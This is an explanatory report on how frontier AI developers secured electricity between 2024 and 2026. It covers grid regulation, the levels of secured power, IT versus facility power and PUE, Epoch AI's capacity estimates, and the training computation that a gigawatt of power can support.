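# Secured electricity for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026: who holds it, and how many organizations could power a training run

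## How AI data centers get their electricity, and who runs them

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips used to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest can now use as much electricity as a city. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies that build and host the most advanced models signed contracts for as much power as large power stations produce. They bought the output of nuclear plants, put gas turbines beside their buildings, and rented gigawatts of capacity from one another.

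Computing equipment is a larger expense for an AI data center than electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the working notes of a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the capital cost of a site at about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment it can run. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that. But chips produce no revenue without power, so a company that has bought them will put considerable effort into getting it. The number of organizations that can train a leading-edge model therefore depends partly on who has electricity, where, and by what date.

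### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is the total electricity used over a period, or power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

One large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. Seattle uses around 9 TWh a year, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* converts to an average of 1 GW. San Diego averages about 800 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A city's demand varies with the hour and the weather, however. A 1 GW data center matches Seattle's average demand but is well below its peak, which Ostrovsky (2026) puts at roughly 1.7 GW in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

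Data centers use power more steadily than cities, but Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance bring their average consumption down to 60–80% of capacity. A site with 1 GW of capacity would therefore use between 5.3 and 7.0 TWh a year. The grid still has to be able to deliver the full gigawatt at any moment, which is why contracts and headlines give figures in gigawatts rather than terawatt-hours.

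### From the power plant to the chip

At the power plant, a transformer raises the voltage of the electricity, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over long distances. Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation beside the data center, where other transformers lower the voltage. Cables then run to the buildings and to the server racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes.

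According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the electricity a site consumes powers the AI chips. Cooling uses a good part of the rest. This is one reason two accurate figures for the same site can differ. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while facility power covers the whole site and is 20–50% higher.

Most sites also have rows of diesel generators in case the main supply fails; the plans for one Amazon site that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of them. Some sites have their own gas plant, but even these usually end up with a grid connection. For example, the plan for Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, was to start with power from on-site gas generation and add grid power later.

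In the United States, the utility owns the local wires and sells electricity to the data center, and in much of the country it also owns power plants. The utility negotiates how much power it will supply and when supply will begin, and a state commission oversees its rates. State and local authorities decide where power plants and most new lines may go.

A regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network that the utilities share. The largest operator, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. PJM decides which plants run from hour to hour and operates the wholesale market. It owns no power lines, but it works out what the network needs before a new plant or a very large customer can connect safely.

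The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales between states and the rates for using transmission lines, and PJM needs its approval to change the rules of the regional grid. FERC lists retail sales and the construction of power plants among the matters outside its responsibility. It also does not typically approve new transmission lines, as Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* explains, although its control over how builders recover their costs affects how many lines are built. FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid, which lies almost entirely within the state.

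No single body can guarantee a data center a gigawatt of power. FERC can order a grid operator to study connection requests faster, but it cannot make a state approve a transmission line that the study shows is needed.

### Why the connection can take longer than the building

AI companies now build data centers quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on projections. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, planned to reach 1.2 GW in two years. The fastest builder has been Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, which brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

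Getting power from the grid takes longer. When a customer asks for hundreds of megawatts, engineers at the utility and the grid operator must check whether the existing lines and plants can carry the extra load in the worst hours of the year. Often they can't, and someone has to build new lines, substations or transformers, which may require land and permits far from the data center. A large data center that wants full service from PJM would probably have to wait until every necessary upgrade is complete, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a guide for developers by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Other projects are also waiting in the regional queues, and another law firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026), describes the backlogs as multi-year.

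Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by the end of 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US generation, so the country as a whole is not about to run out of electricity. The hard part is getting a gigawatt to one site when demand peaks. At other times the grid has plenty of spare capacity. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the grid could have 76 GW to spare if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. He adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Training, in particular, needs high power for long periods.

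Since late 2025 the federal government has been trying to shorten the wait, which has raised the question of who has jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to write rules for customers of 20 MW or more. The department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction when such customers connect directly to the interstate transmission system, according to White & Case. In December FERC ordered PJM to offer a faster, interruptible service for some data centers beside power plants. On June 18, 2026, FERC told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large customers. Willkie Farr & Gallagher expected the immediate effect on data centers to be limited.

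On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had wanted to be able to curtail those that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC found that this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. On November 16, PJM proposed studying new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC accepts the proposal, any construction the review calls for would take additional time. That gives a company with tens of billions of dollars of chips on order a reason to build its own gas plant in the meantime, and several have done so.

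### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. Chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of data, and a single training run lasts weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot's reply around 10¹⁴. By those estimates, one run takes as much computation as about a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users.

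Both kinds of work can happen in the same building, but their power needs differ. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so it is simplest to keep them together, and a big run needs a lot of power at one site or a few closely linked ones. Inference is easier to spread across distant sites. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to go from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may need ten seconds to write a long answer, so the user doesn't notice the distance. Ten 100 MW sites can serve customers about as well as one 1 GW site, but for training they are a poor substitute unless the developer can link them.

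A company can also use only part of its total electricity for one training run. Some goes to serving customers, and some to experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Several tenants may also share one data center.

### Owners, renters and hosts

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the computing capacity that their AI labs use. Google's lab is Google DeepMind, and SpaceX's is SpaceXAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all of their capacity, mainly from the large cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The biggest AI sites of these cloud companies are mostly used for other companies' models, though Microsoft also develops its own.

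The five largest sites in late November 2026 show how the roles combine. The capacities are Epoch AI's estimates of operating IT power, and the users come from its records for each site.

| Site | Owner | Users | Operating IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
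| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW |

Meta is the only company that both owns one of these sites and is its sole user. SpaceX is a landlord as well as a developer. It shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and the older Colossus 1, also in Memphis, now serves Anthropic. Google does not appear in the table because it has spread its capacity over more than a dozen smaller campuses, several of them in Nebraska and Ohio. Specialist landlords such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack rent out smaller sites.

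Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies usually called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chips. A list of the biggest owners would therefore leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. A list of users would include them, but the evidence for it would be weaker. Satellite images can show a building's cooling equipment but not who rents the building, and companies often keep secret who the tenants are and how much space they rent.

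### From 100 megawatts to a gigawatt

At the start of 2024, the largest AI site in Epoch AI's data was a Microsoft site that served OpenAI, with 95 MW of operating IT power. Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, reached 237 MW in August 2024, and Colossus 1 passed it with 278 MW in February 2025. New Carlisle set the next three records, with 398 MW in June 2025, 626 MW in December and 910 MW in March 2026.

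The date of the first gigawatt site depends on whether the measure is facility power or IT power. Epoch AI usually adds 20% for cooling and other overheads at an Amazon site, which brings New Carlisle's 910 MW of IT power in March 2026 to nearly 1.1 GW of facility power. Its IT power alone passed 1 GW in the autumn, and it ranked first on November 6 with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 overtook it later that month. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and four out of five of its dates to be within six months.

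Those margins could change which site came first, but they are small compared with the growth. The record doubled about every ten months between mid-2024 and mid-2026.

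## What it means for power to be secured

The electricity and technology industries have no agreed definition of "secured" power. A workable one is that some party has a legal duty to supply the power at a known place from a known date. A site can meet this definition years before it draws any electricity, but even a detailed plan doesn't meet it without a supplier.

### From announcement to operation

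Capacity falls into one of four levels, each requiring different evidence. The example of announced capacity below comes from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The contracted example comes from Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand*, and the other two come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

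| Level | Meaning | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company plans to have the power, but nobody has to supply it | Press release, request to a utility, letter of intent | Data City, 5 GW (scale not stated), with no visible building work by June 2026 |
| Contracted | Another party has a legal duty to supply the power, or computing that runs on it | Signed utility agreement, lease or cloud contract | OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia, 3.2 GW of facility power, July 2026 |
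| Under construction | Building has started, but the site cannot draw the power yet | Building permits; images of cleared land, foundations and steel | Shackelford County, Texas, 1,400 MW of IT power, July 2026 |
| Operating | The site can draw the power today | Installed cooling equipment, company statements that buildings are running | Stargate Abilene, 824 MW of IT power, November 2026 |

Announced capacity is by far the largest category because announcing it costs so little. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, compared with a record demand in Texas of about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity.

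Contracts vary too. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the data centers of northern Virginia, has three kinds, which Blackwell (2026), the director of its data center practice, described in a letter to PJM. A customer who signs an engineering letter of authorization pays a $250,000 deposit for a study that takes 9 to 12 months. The customer learns what the site needs, what it will cost and roughly when power could arrive, and can then withdraw. Under a construction letter, the customer must repay Dominion's spending if the project is canceled and pay deposits on equipment with long delivery times. Dominion does not reserve capacity until this stage. An electric service agreement fixes the amount of power and the collateral, and Dominion will not install a meter without one.

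Dominion told investors that these contracts totaled 47 GW in July 2025. Engineering letters accounted for 30.1 GW, construction letters for 7.1 GW and service agreements for 9.8 GW. Nearly two-thirds of the "contracted" total was therefore for studies that committed the customer to nothing further. *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the total grew by more than 5 GW in the first half of 2026, from a base of over 48 GW.

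The other 16.9 GW meets the definition of secured power, but customers reserve far more than they use. Combined demand from Dominion's data center customers peaked at 4 GW in 2025, and the company does not expect that peak to reach 16.6 GW until 2046.

### Five tests of a claim

Most claims of secured power can be classified by how much power is involved, where it will be delivered, when delivery starts, who has to supply it, and whether the permits and equipment have been obtained. For Project Camellia, in Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI has contracted with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, which the utility is to deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. The contract settles the first four points, but financing and much of the infrastructure planning were still incomplete in July 2026.

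PowerPlay AI, a developer, announced 400 MW for the Abilene area two days earlier, with delivery in 2028. It had assembled land but was still choosing a company to build the gas plant. Data Center Frontier noted that PowerPlay AI had not disclosed the exact location, its partner, or whether the 400 MW was utility capacity or IT power.

What a company can do with the power depends on where it is delivered, when, and by whom. Electricity from a substation in Georgia cannot run chips in Texas, and a gigawatt due in 2032 cannot help a developer train a model in 2028. If the supplier is named, the customer can hold it to the delivery date.

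Permits and equipment can stop a project that has everything else. By April 2026, Oracle's Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had a builder, a tenant and foundation work under way, but no assured source of power. Its electricity was to come from gas turbines on the site. That month Oracle withdrew its permit applications for the turbines and applied for fuel cells instead, which still need gas from a new pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May FERC opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power to 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027.

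As a rule of thumb, Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past its riskiest phase when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, approved permits, and a defined source of power. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because such orders require deposits.

### IT power, facility power and PUE

The amount of power at a site can mean either its IT power or its facility power. IT power covers servers, network hardware and storage, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, a site with 1,000 MW of facility power has 800 MW of IT power.

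Operators usually publish PUE as an annual average, the energy a site uses in a year divided by the energy its computers use. Google's average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025. But a grid connection has to supply enough power for the hottest afternoon, when cooling needs the most electricity. Epoch AI therefore uses peak PUE, the ratio of a site's total power capacity to the capacity of its computers. Unless it has better evidence for a site, it assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

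Vantage, for example, gives the size of the Shackelford County campus it is building for Oracle and OpenAI as 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the project's US sites, lists the campus at about 2 GW because it uses facility power throughout. The hot Texas summers and the campus's planned closed-loop cooling, which saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, suggest a peak PUE of around 1.4, and 1.4 GW × 1.4 = 1.96 GW.

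Both figures are sound, but they should not be mixed in one ranking. In Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking of sites by planned IT power, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is first with 2,263 MW, Amazon's New Carlisle is second with 1,925 MW, and Colossus 2 is fifth with 1,531 MW. Shackelford County, with 1,400 MW, is outside the top five. Using the 2 GW figure instead would move it to second, ahead of New Carlisle, even though New Carlisle is larger on either measure. New Carlisle's planned facility power is about 2.3 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2.

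Companies often don't say whether a capacity figure refers to IT power or total power, and Epoch AI found that the published capacities of the Stargate sites mixed the two. Hut 8, a developer with a campus in Texas, reports both. In July 2026 it had contracts for 949 MW of IT power, supported by 1,330 MW from utilities, about 1.4 times as much.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Many operators publish neither figure, so much of what outsiders know about operating capacity comes from estimates. Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and at most modern AI sites the machines that remove the heat stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Analysts identify the type of machine, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds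 of cooling products converts those measurements into cooling capacity. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

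When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable method. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for the other computing equipment. Air-quality permit applications provide another check because they list the backup generators. The generators' combined output often approximates the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than that. Repeated satellite images show when land was cleared, buildings were roofed and cooling units arrived.

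Epoch AI had six sources for Stargate Abilene, with figures for facility power that ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. It settled on 147 MW per building, or just under 1.2 GW for all eight.

Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI's general margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so if it estimates a site's IT power at 1,000 MW, there is a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside the range of roughly 715 to 1,400 MW. Confusing IT power with total facility power at a site with a PUE of 1.4 also produces an error of a factor of 1.4.

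Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause worse errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The model does not work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Photographs also don't always show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI had estimated that Abilene reached 600 MW of facility power on April 1, 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an Oracle post then implied only 200 MW of IT power on April 22, or about 300 MW for the whole facility, so Epoch AI halved its estimate.

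Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the sites it tracks held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. A company's total in the database is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count.

### One gigawatt, five announcements

Adding up company announcements can count the same power several times. In a hypothetical example, five companies each report 1 GW for the same campus, which has 1 GW of facility power, so their announcements total 5 GW. The local utility tells investors it has signed a contract for 1 GW of new demand. The builder announces a 1 GW campus. A cloud company leases the buildings, fills them with chips and adds 1 GW to its expansion plans. An AI developer rents the computing capacity and announces 1 GW for its next models. The chipmaker reports an order for 1 GW of systems.

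Repeated announcements of the same power can be hard to recognize because they differ in size and timing. For a 1,000 MW campus with a PUE of 1.25, the chip maker might give its order as 800 MW, which would look like a separate project. The utility might announce its contract two years before the AI developer announces its own.

Largely the same companies are involved in Shackelford County, where Vantage is building the campus, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. All three can truthfully include the site's 1.4 GW of IT power in their plans. Epoch AI records the owner and the user of the chips separately, so each site can be counted once by owner or once by user. Adding Oracle's total to OpenAI's would count Shackelford County twice.

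### Chips measured in gigawatts

The largest gigawatt figures of 2025 came from chip supply agreements. On September 22, 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt went into service, according to NVIDIA (2025). The following month, OpenAI announced agreements for 6 GW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and for 10 GW of chips that it would design itself and develop with Broadcom.

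In these agreements, a gigawatt means the number of chips that would draw a gigawatt when running. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, 10 GW implies about $260 billion of equipment. The agreements don't include the electricity to run the chips, whereas a cloud contract quoted in gigawatts does, because the cloud company has to provide machines that are already running.

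The Nvidia letter stated an amount and a starting date, the second half of 2026. The announcement named no site, and no utility or power plant had to supply anything. Nvidia's money, which was meant to help pay for data centers and power, was also uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no final agreement in December 2025, and Nvidia was warning shareholders that there might never be one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters on February 1, 2026, that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says*, 2026). Later that month the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

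The AMD agreement was firmer. AllMind AI, a financial news service, described it as binding, with warrants (rights to buy AMD shares) that depend on milestones. But the agreement secures only chips, and OpenAI must still find sites with the power to run them.

Together the three agreements came to 26 GW. In April 2026, OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States had just over 9 GW of planned facility power, of which 0.3 GW was operating. Adding the two figures would count some of the power twice, since many of the chips would go into those buildings.

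A later Nvidia deal did not itself supply electricity, but it came much closer to securing power because it covered a particular site with a landlord, a tenant and a lease. In August 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia guaranteed obligations for the land, power and buildings of an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years and fill it almost exclusively with Nvidia equipment. Hudson Labs puts the capacity at 4.25 GW of IT power and the limit of the guarantees at $105 billion.

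### "Bragawatts" and the case for announcing early

People in the energy business coined the word "bragawatt" more than a decade ago for wind and solar projects that had no chance of being built. Waldemar Szlezak, head of infrastructure at the investment firm KKR, applied it to AI in 2025, according to a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *How do you measure AI firms’ gargantuan energy plans?*. Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at a supply-chain company, told the Times that the projects most likely to be bragawatts were those of a gigawatt or more and those whose developer had not yet secured land. Mark McComiskey of the developer AVAIO Digital said in Energy Central's *Too Many Data Center Developers Claim 'I've Got a Gigawatt'* that getting a gigawatt from the grid would take more than ten years at most sites, although rivals promise it by 2028.

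Even at Abilene, one of the most advanced campuses, plans exceeded the power supply. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that the campus could grow to 20 buildings. People involved told The Information late that year that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready.

Taking announcements at face value can also make the build-out look weaker than it is. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported an estimate by Sightline Climate, a research firm, that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW of US data centers due that year was under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's capacity faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the projects counted as missing had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis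 sells a competing forecast, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its objection is reasonable because a project that had no permits or equipment was never on schedule.

Developers have good reasons to announce projects early. A new developer may have land and a gas supply but no tenant, and an announcement is a way to find one. When APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, it was openly looking for partners. Nothing more had come of it a year later. Cloudburst, another developer, announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025, before it had many of the approvals it needed. It broke ground on the first 50 MW that November and won the county's approval in April 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought its target of opening that phase by the end of 2026 was too optimistic.

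Suppliers and lenders need notice as well. Several large makers of electrical equipment have no free capacity for three or four years, and a new factory can take two or three years to open. Manufacturers have little reason to expand unless they can see demand coming. Lenders want to see a tenant before construction begins, and a large, long-term lease lets a developer borrow to build. In July 2026, Hut 8 signed a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease for 352 MW of IT power, almost two years before it expected to deliver the first hall of that phase.

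But these are arguments for committing early, and a press release doesn't commit a company to anything. Equipment makers ration their production by requiring deposits, and buyers of on-site power systems typically pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. Texas has begun to require a similar commitment from customers who want a grid connection. Under a state law, Senate Bill 6, they must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts in supply when the grid is short of power. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests slowed once the law took effect.

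## How much power a frontier training run needs

Two formulas link the power at a site to the size of the training run it can support:

Facility power = number of chips × IT power per chip × PUE

Training computation = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time

The power a training run needs and the computation it performs both depend on the number of chips. A company that knows its power supply can therefore work out how many chips it can run, and then how much computation they will do in a given number of days. The unit of computation is the operation, a single addition or multiplication.

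The IT power per chip is about twice the chip's own rating. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server raises that to 1,275 watts, and network and storage equipment raise it to 1,453 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At a PUE of 1.3, each H100 therefore needs nearly 1,900 watts of facility power. The chip accounts for 37% of that, close to the 40% given in Epoch AI's collection of findings, *AI energy use*.

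The peak rate is the number of operations per second in the manufacturer's specification. It depends on precision, which is how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and half as many with 16-bit numbers, which are more exact. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives 30–40% as typical.

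### One gigawatt for 90 days

Suppose a site has 1 GW of facility power and a PUE of 1.3, and is filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, the type installed at Abilene. Epoch AI puts the IT power of a GB200 at 2,090 watts and its peak 8-bit rate at 2.53 times that of an H100.

- IT power: 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 = 769 MW
- Chips: 769 MW ÷ 2,090 W = about 370,000
- H100-equivalents: 370,000 × 2.53 = about 930,000
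- Peak rate: 930,000 × 1,979 trillion = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations per second
- Computation in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 30% utilization: 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations

The run would draw less than 1 GW on average. In its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak. On that basis, 90 days of training would use 1.6 TWh, roughly what Seattle uses in two months.

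The result depends heavily on precision and utilization:

| Precision | 30% utilization | 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |

Most of the models EPRI examined in 2025 were trained with 16-bit numbers, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used 8-bit numbers for part of its V3 model. EPRI expected others to follow soon but doubted that they would get the full doubling in practice, because lower precision can make training less effective and reduce utilization. The 8-bit row is therefore somewhat optimistic.

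The estimate also depends on the PUE and the chip. A PUE of 1.1 would raise it from 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations to 5.1 × 10²⁷, and a PUE of 1.5 would lower it to 3.7 × 10²⁷. The same gigawatt could instead power about 530,000 H100s, which would do 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Switching from H100s to the newer chip therefore adds about 75% to the computation for the same electricity.

A developer with less power can also train for longer. A run that uses 0.5 GW for 180 days does as much computation as one that uses 1 GW for 90. Many recent runs have lasted around 100 days, and the longest that EPRI found among large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180. According to an analysis that EPRI cites, chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later and finished on the same day. Competition keeps most runs much shorter.

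### Known training runs

Few developers publish enough to fill in the formulas. The best-documented large runs, with one recent run whose site is known, are these:

| Model | Released | Facility power | Basis of the power figure | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 22 MW | Estimate for the cluster | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 30 MW | 16,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.3 | 4–5 × 10²⁵ |
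| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | About 150 MW | Peak capacity of the site with 100,000 H100s | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 170–340 MW | 100,000 to 200,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.2 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By April 2026 | At most 300 MW at Abilene | Everything operating at the site | Not disclosed |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 come from EPRI. The Llama 3 405B figures are calculated from the two formulas, using EPRI's 90-day run length, 16-bit numbers and 30–40% utilization. Meta's run was close to the frontier in 2024, but it used about a hundredth of the computation in the gigawatt example.

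The total electricity a training run used does not determine how much power it needed, because the same computation can be done with more chips in less time. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh to train Grok 4. That could mean 100,000 chips for 102 days or 200,000 chips for 51 days, and the faster run would need twice the power. xAI was expanding its Colossus 1 site from 100,000 chips to 200,000 at around that time, and EPRI could not tell how many were online when xAI trained the model.

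The two estimates for Grok 4 also imply a fairly efficient run. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ operations by 246 million H100-hours gives 29% of the H100's peak rate at 8 bits, or 57% at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is well above EPRI's typical range, so xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's often vague public statements.

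OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) identifies Abilene as the site and GB200s as the chips used for GPT-5.5, but doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for Abilene a week before publication was 0.3 GW of operating facility power, enough for 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's site records show the same computing capacity there since late December 2025. If OpenAI had used the entire campus for 90 days at 30% of the 8-bit rate, the run would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, a little over twice as many as for Grok 4.

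The 0.3 GW figure is an upper bound on what Abilene contributed, because OpenAI may have used only some of the buildings there for the model. Part of the training may also have run at other sites. Nobody outside the companies has measured the power draw.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By then several sites had far more computing capacity than Colossus 1 had when xAI trained Grok 4. Meta's Prometheus, for example, had an estimated 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Larger runs than Grok 4 have probably taken place, but their developers have not released enough detail for outsiders to estimate their size.

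### Why a run gets only part of a developer's computing

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier. Epoch AI thinks this figure most likely refers to IT power and converts it to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. About one-seventh of the total was at Abilene at the time, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

Developers also use chips to serve users (inference) and to test ideas on smaller models before committing months of computing to a large one (experiments). In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that power for AI was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A developer that kept to that split and put all of its training capacity into one 1 GW run would need about 3 GW in total.

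Training has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model toward what worked. Generating the attempts is similar to inference, so a developer can spread that work across chips in different places more easily than it can spread pretraining. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the computation, a model's total training computation becomes a less reliable guide to how much power it needed at any one site.

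OpenAI's final training runs account for less than a quarter of its research computing, but a single run could still use more than a quarter of the research chips, because the share measures computation over time. A run that used all of a developer's research chips for 90 days would account for just under a quarter of its research computing for the year. The practical limits are how many chips the developer can connect and how long it can postpone its other work on them.

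Owners of large campuses may not need the whole site for one run. Amazon's New Carlisle campus will reportedly be able to support a single very large run for Anthropic, but EPRI notes that Amazon could use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary.

### Spreading a run over several sites

Developers already split training runs across linked sites. The usual method, data parallelism, gives each site a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the data. At every step, each site calculates how the model should change, and the sites combine their results into one update that is applied to every copy. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way in several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar approach in 2025 with two data centers 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run that one company coordinated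 across many sites.

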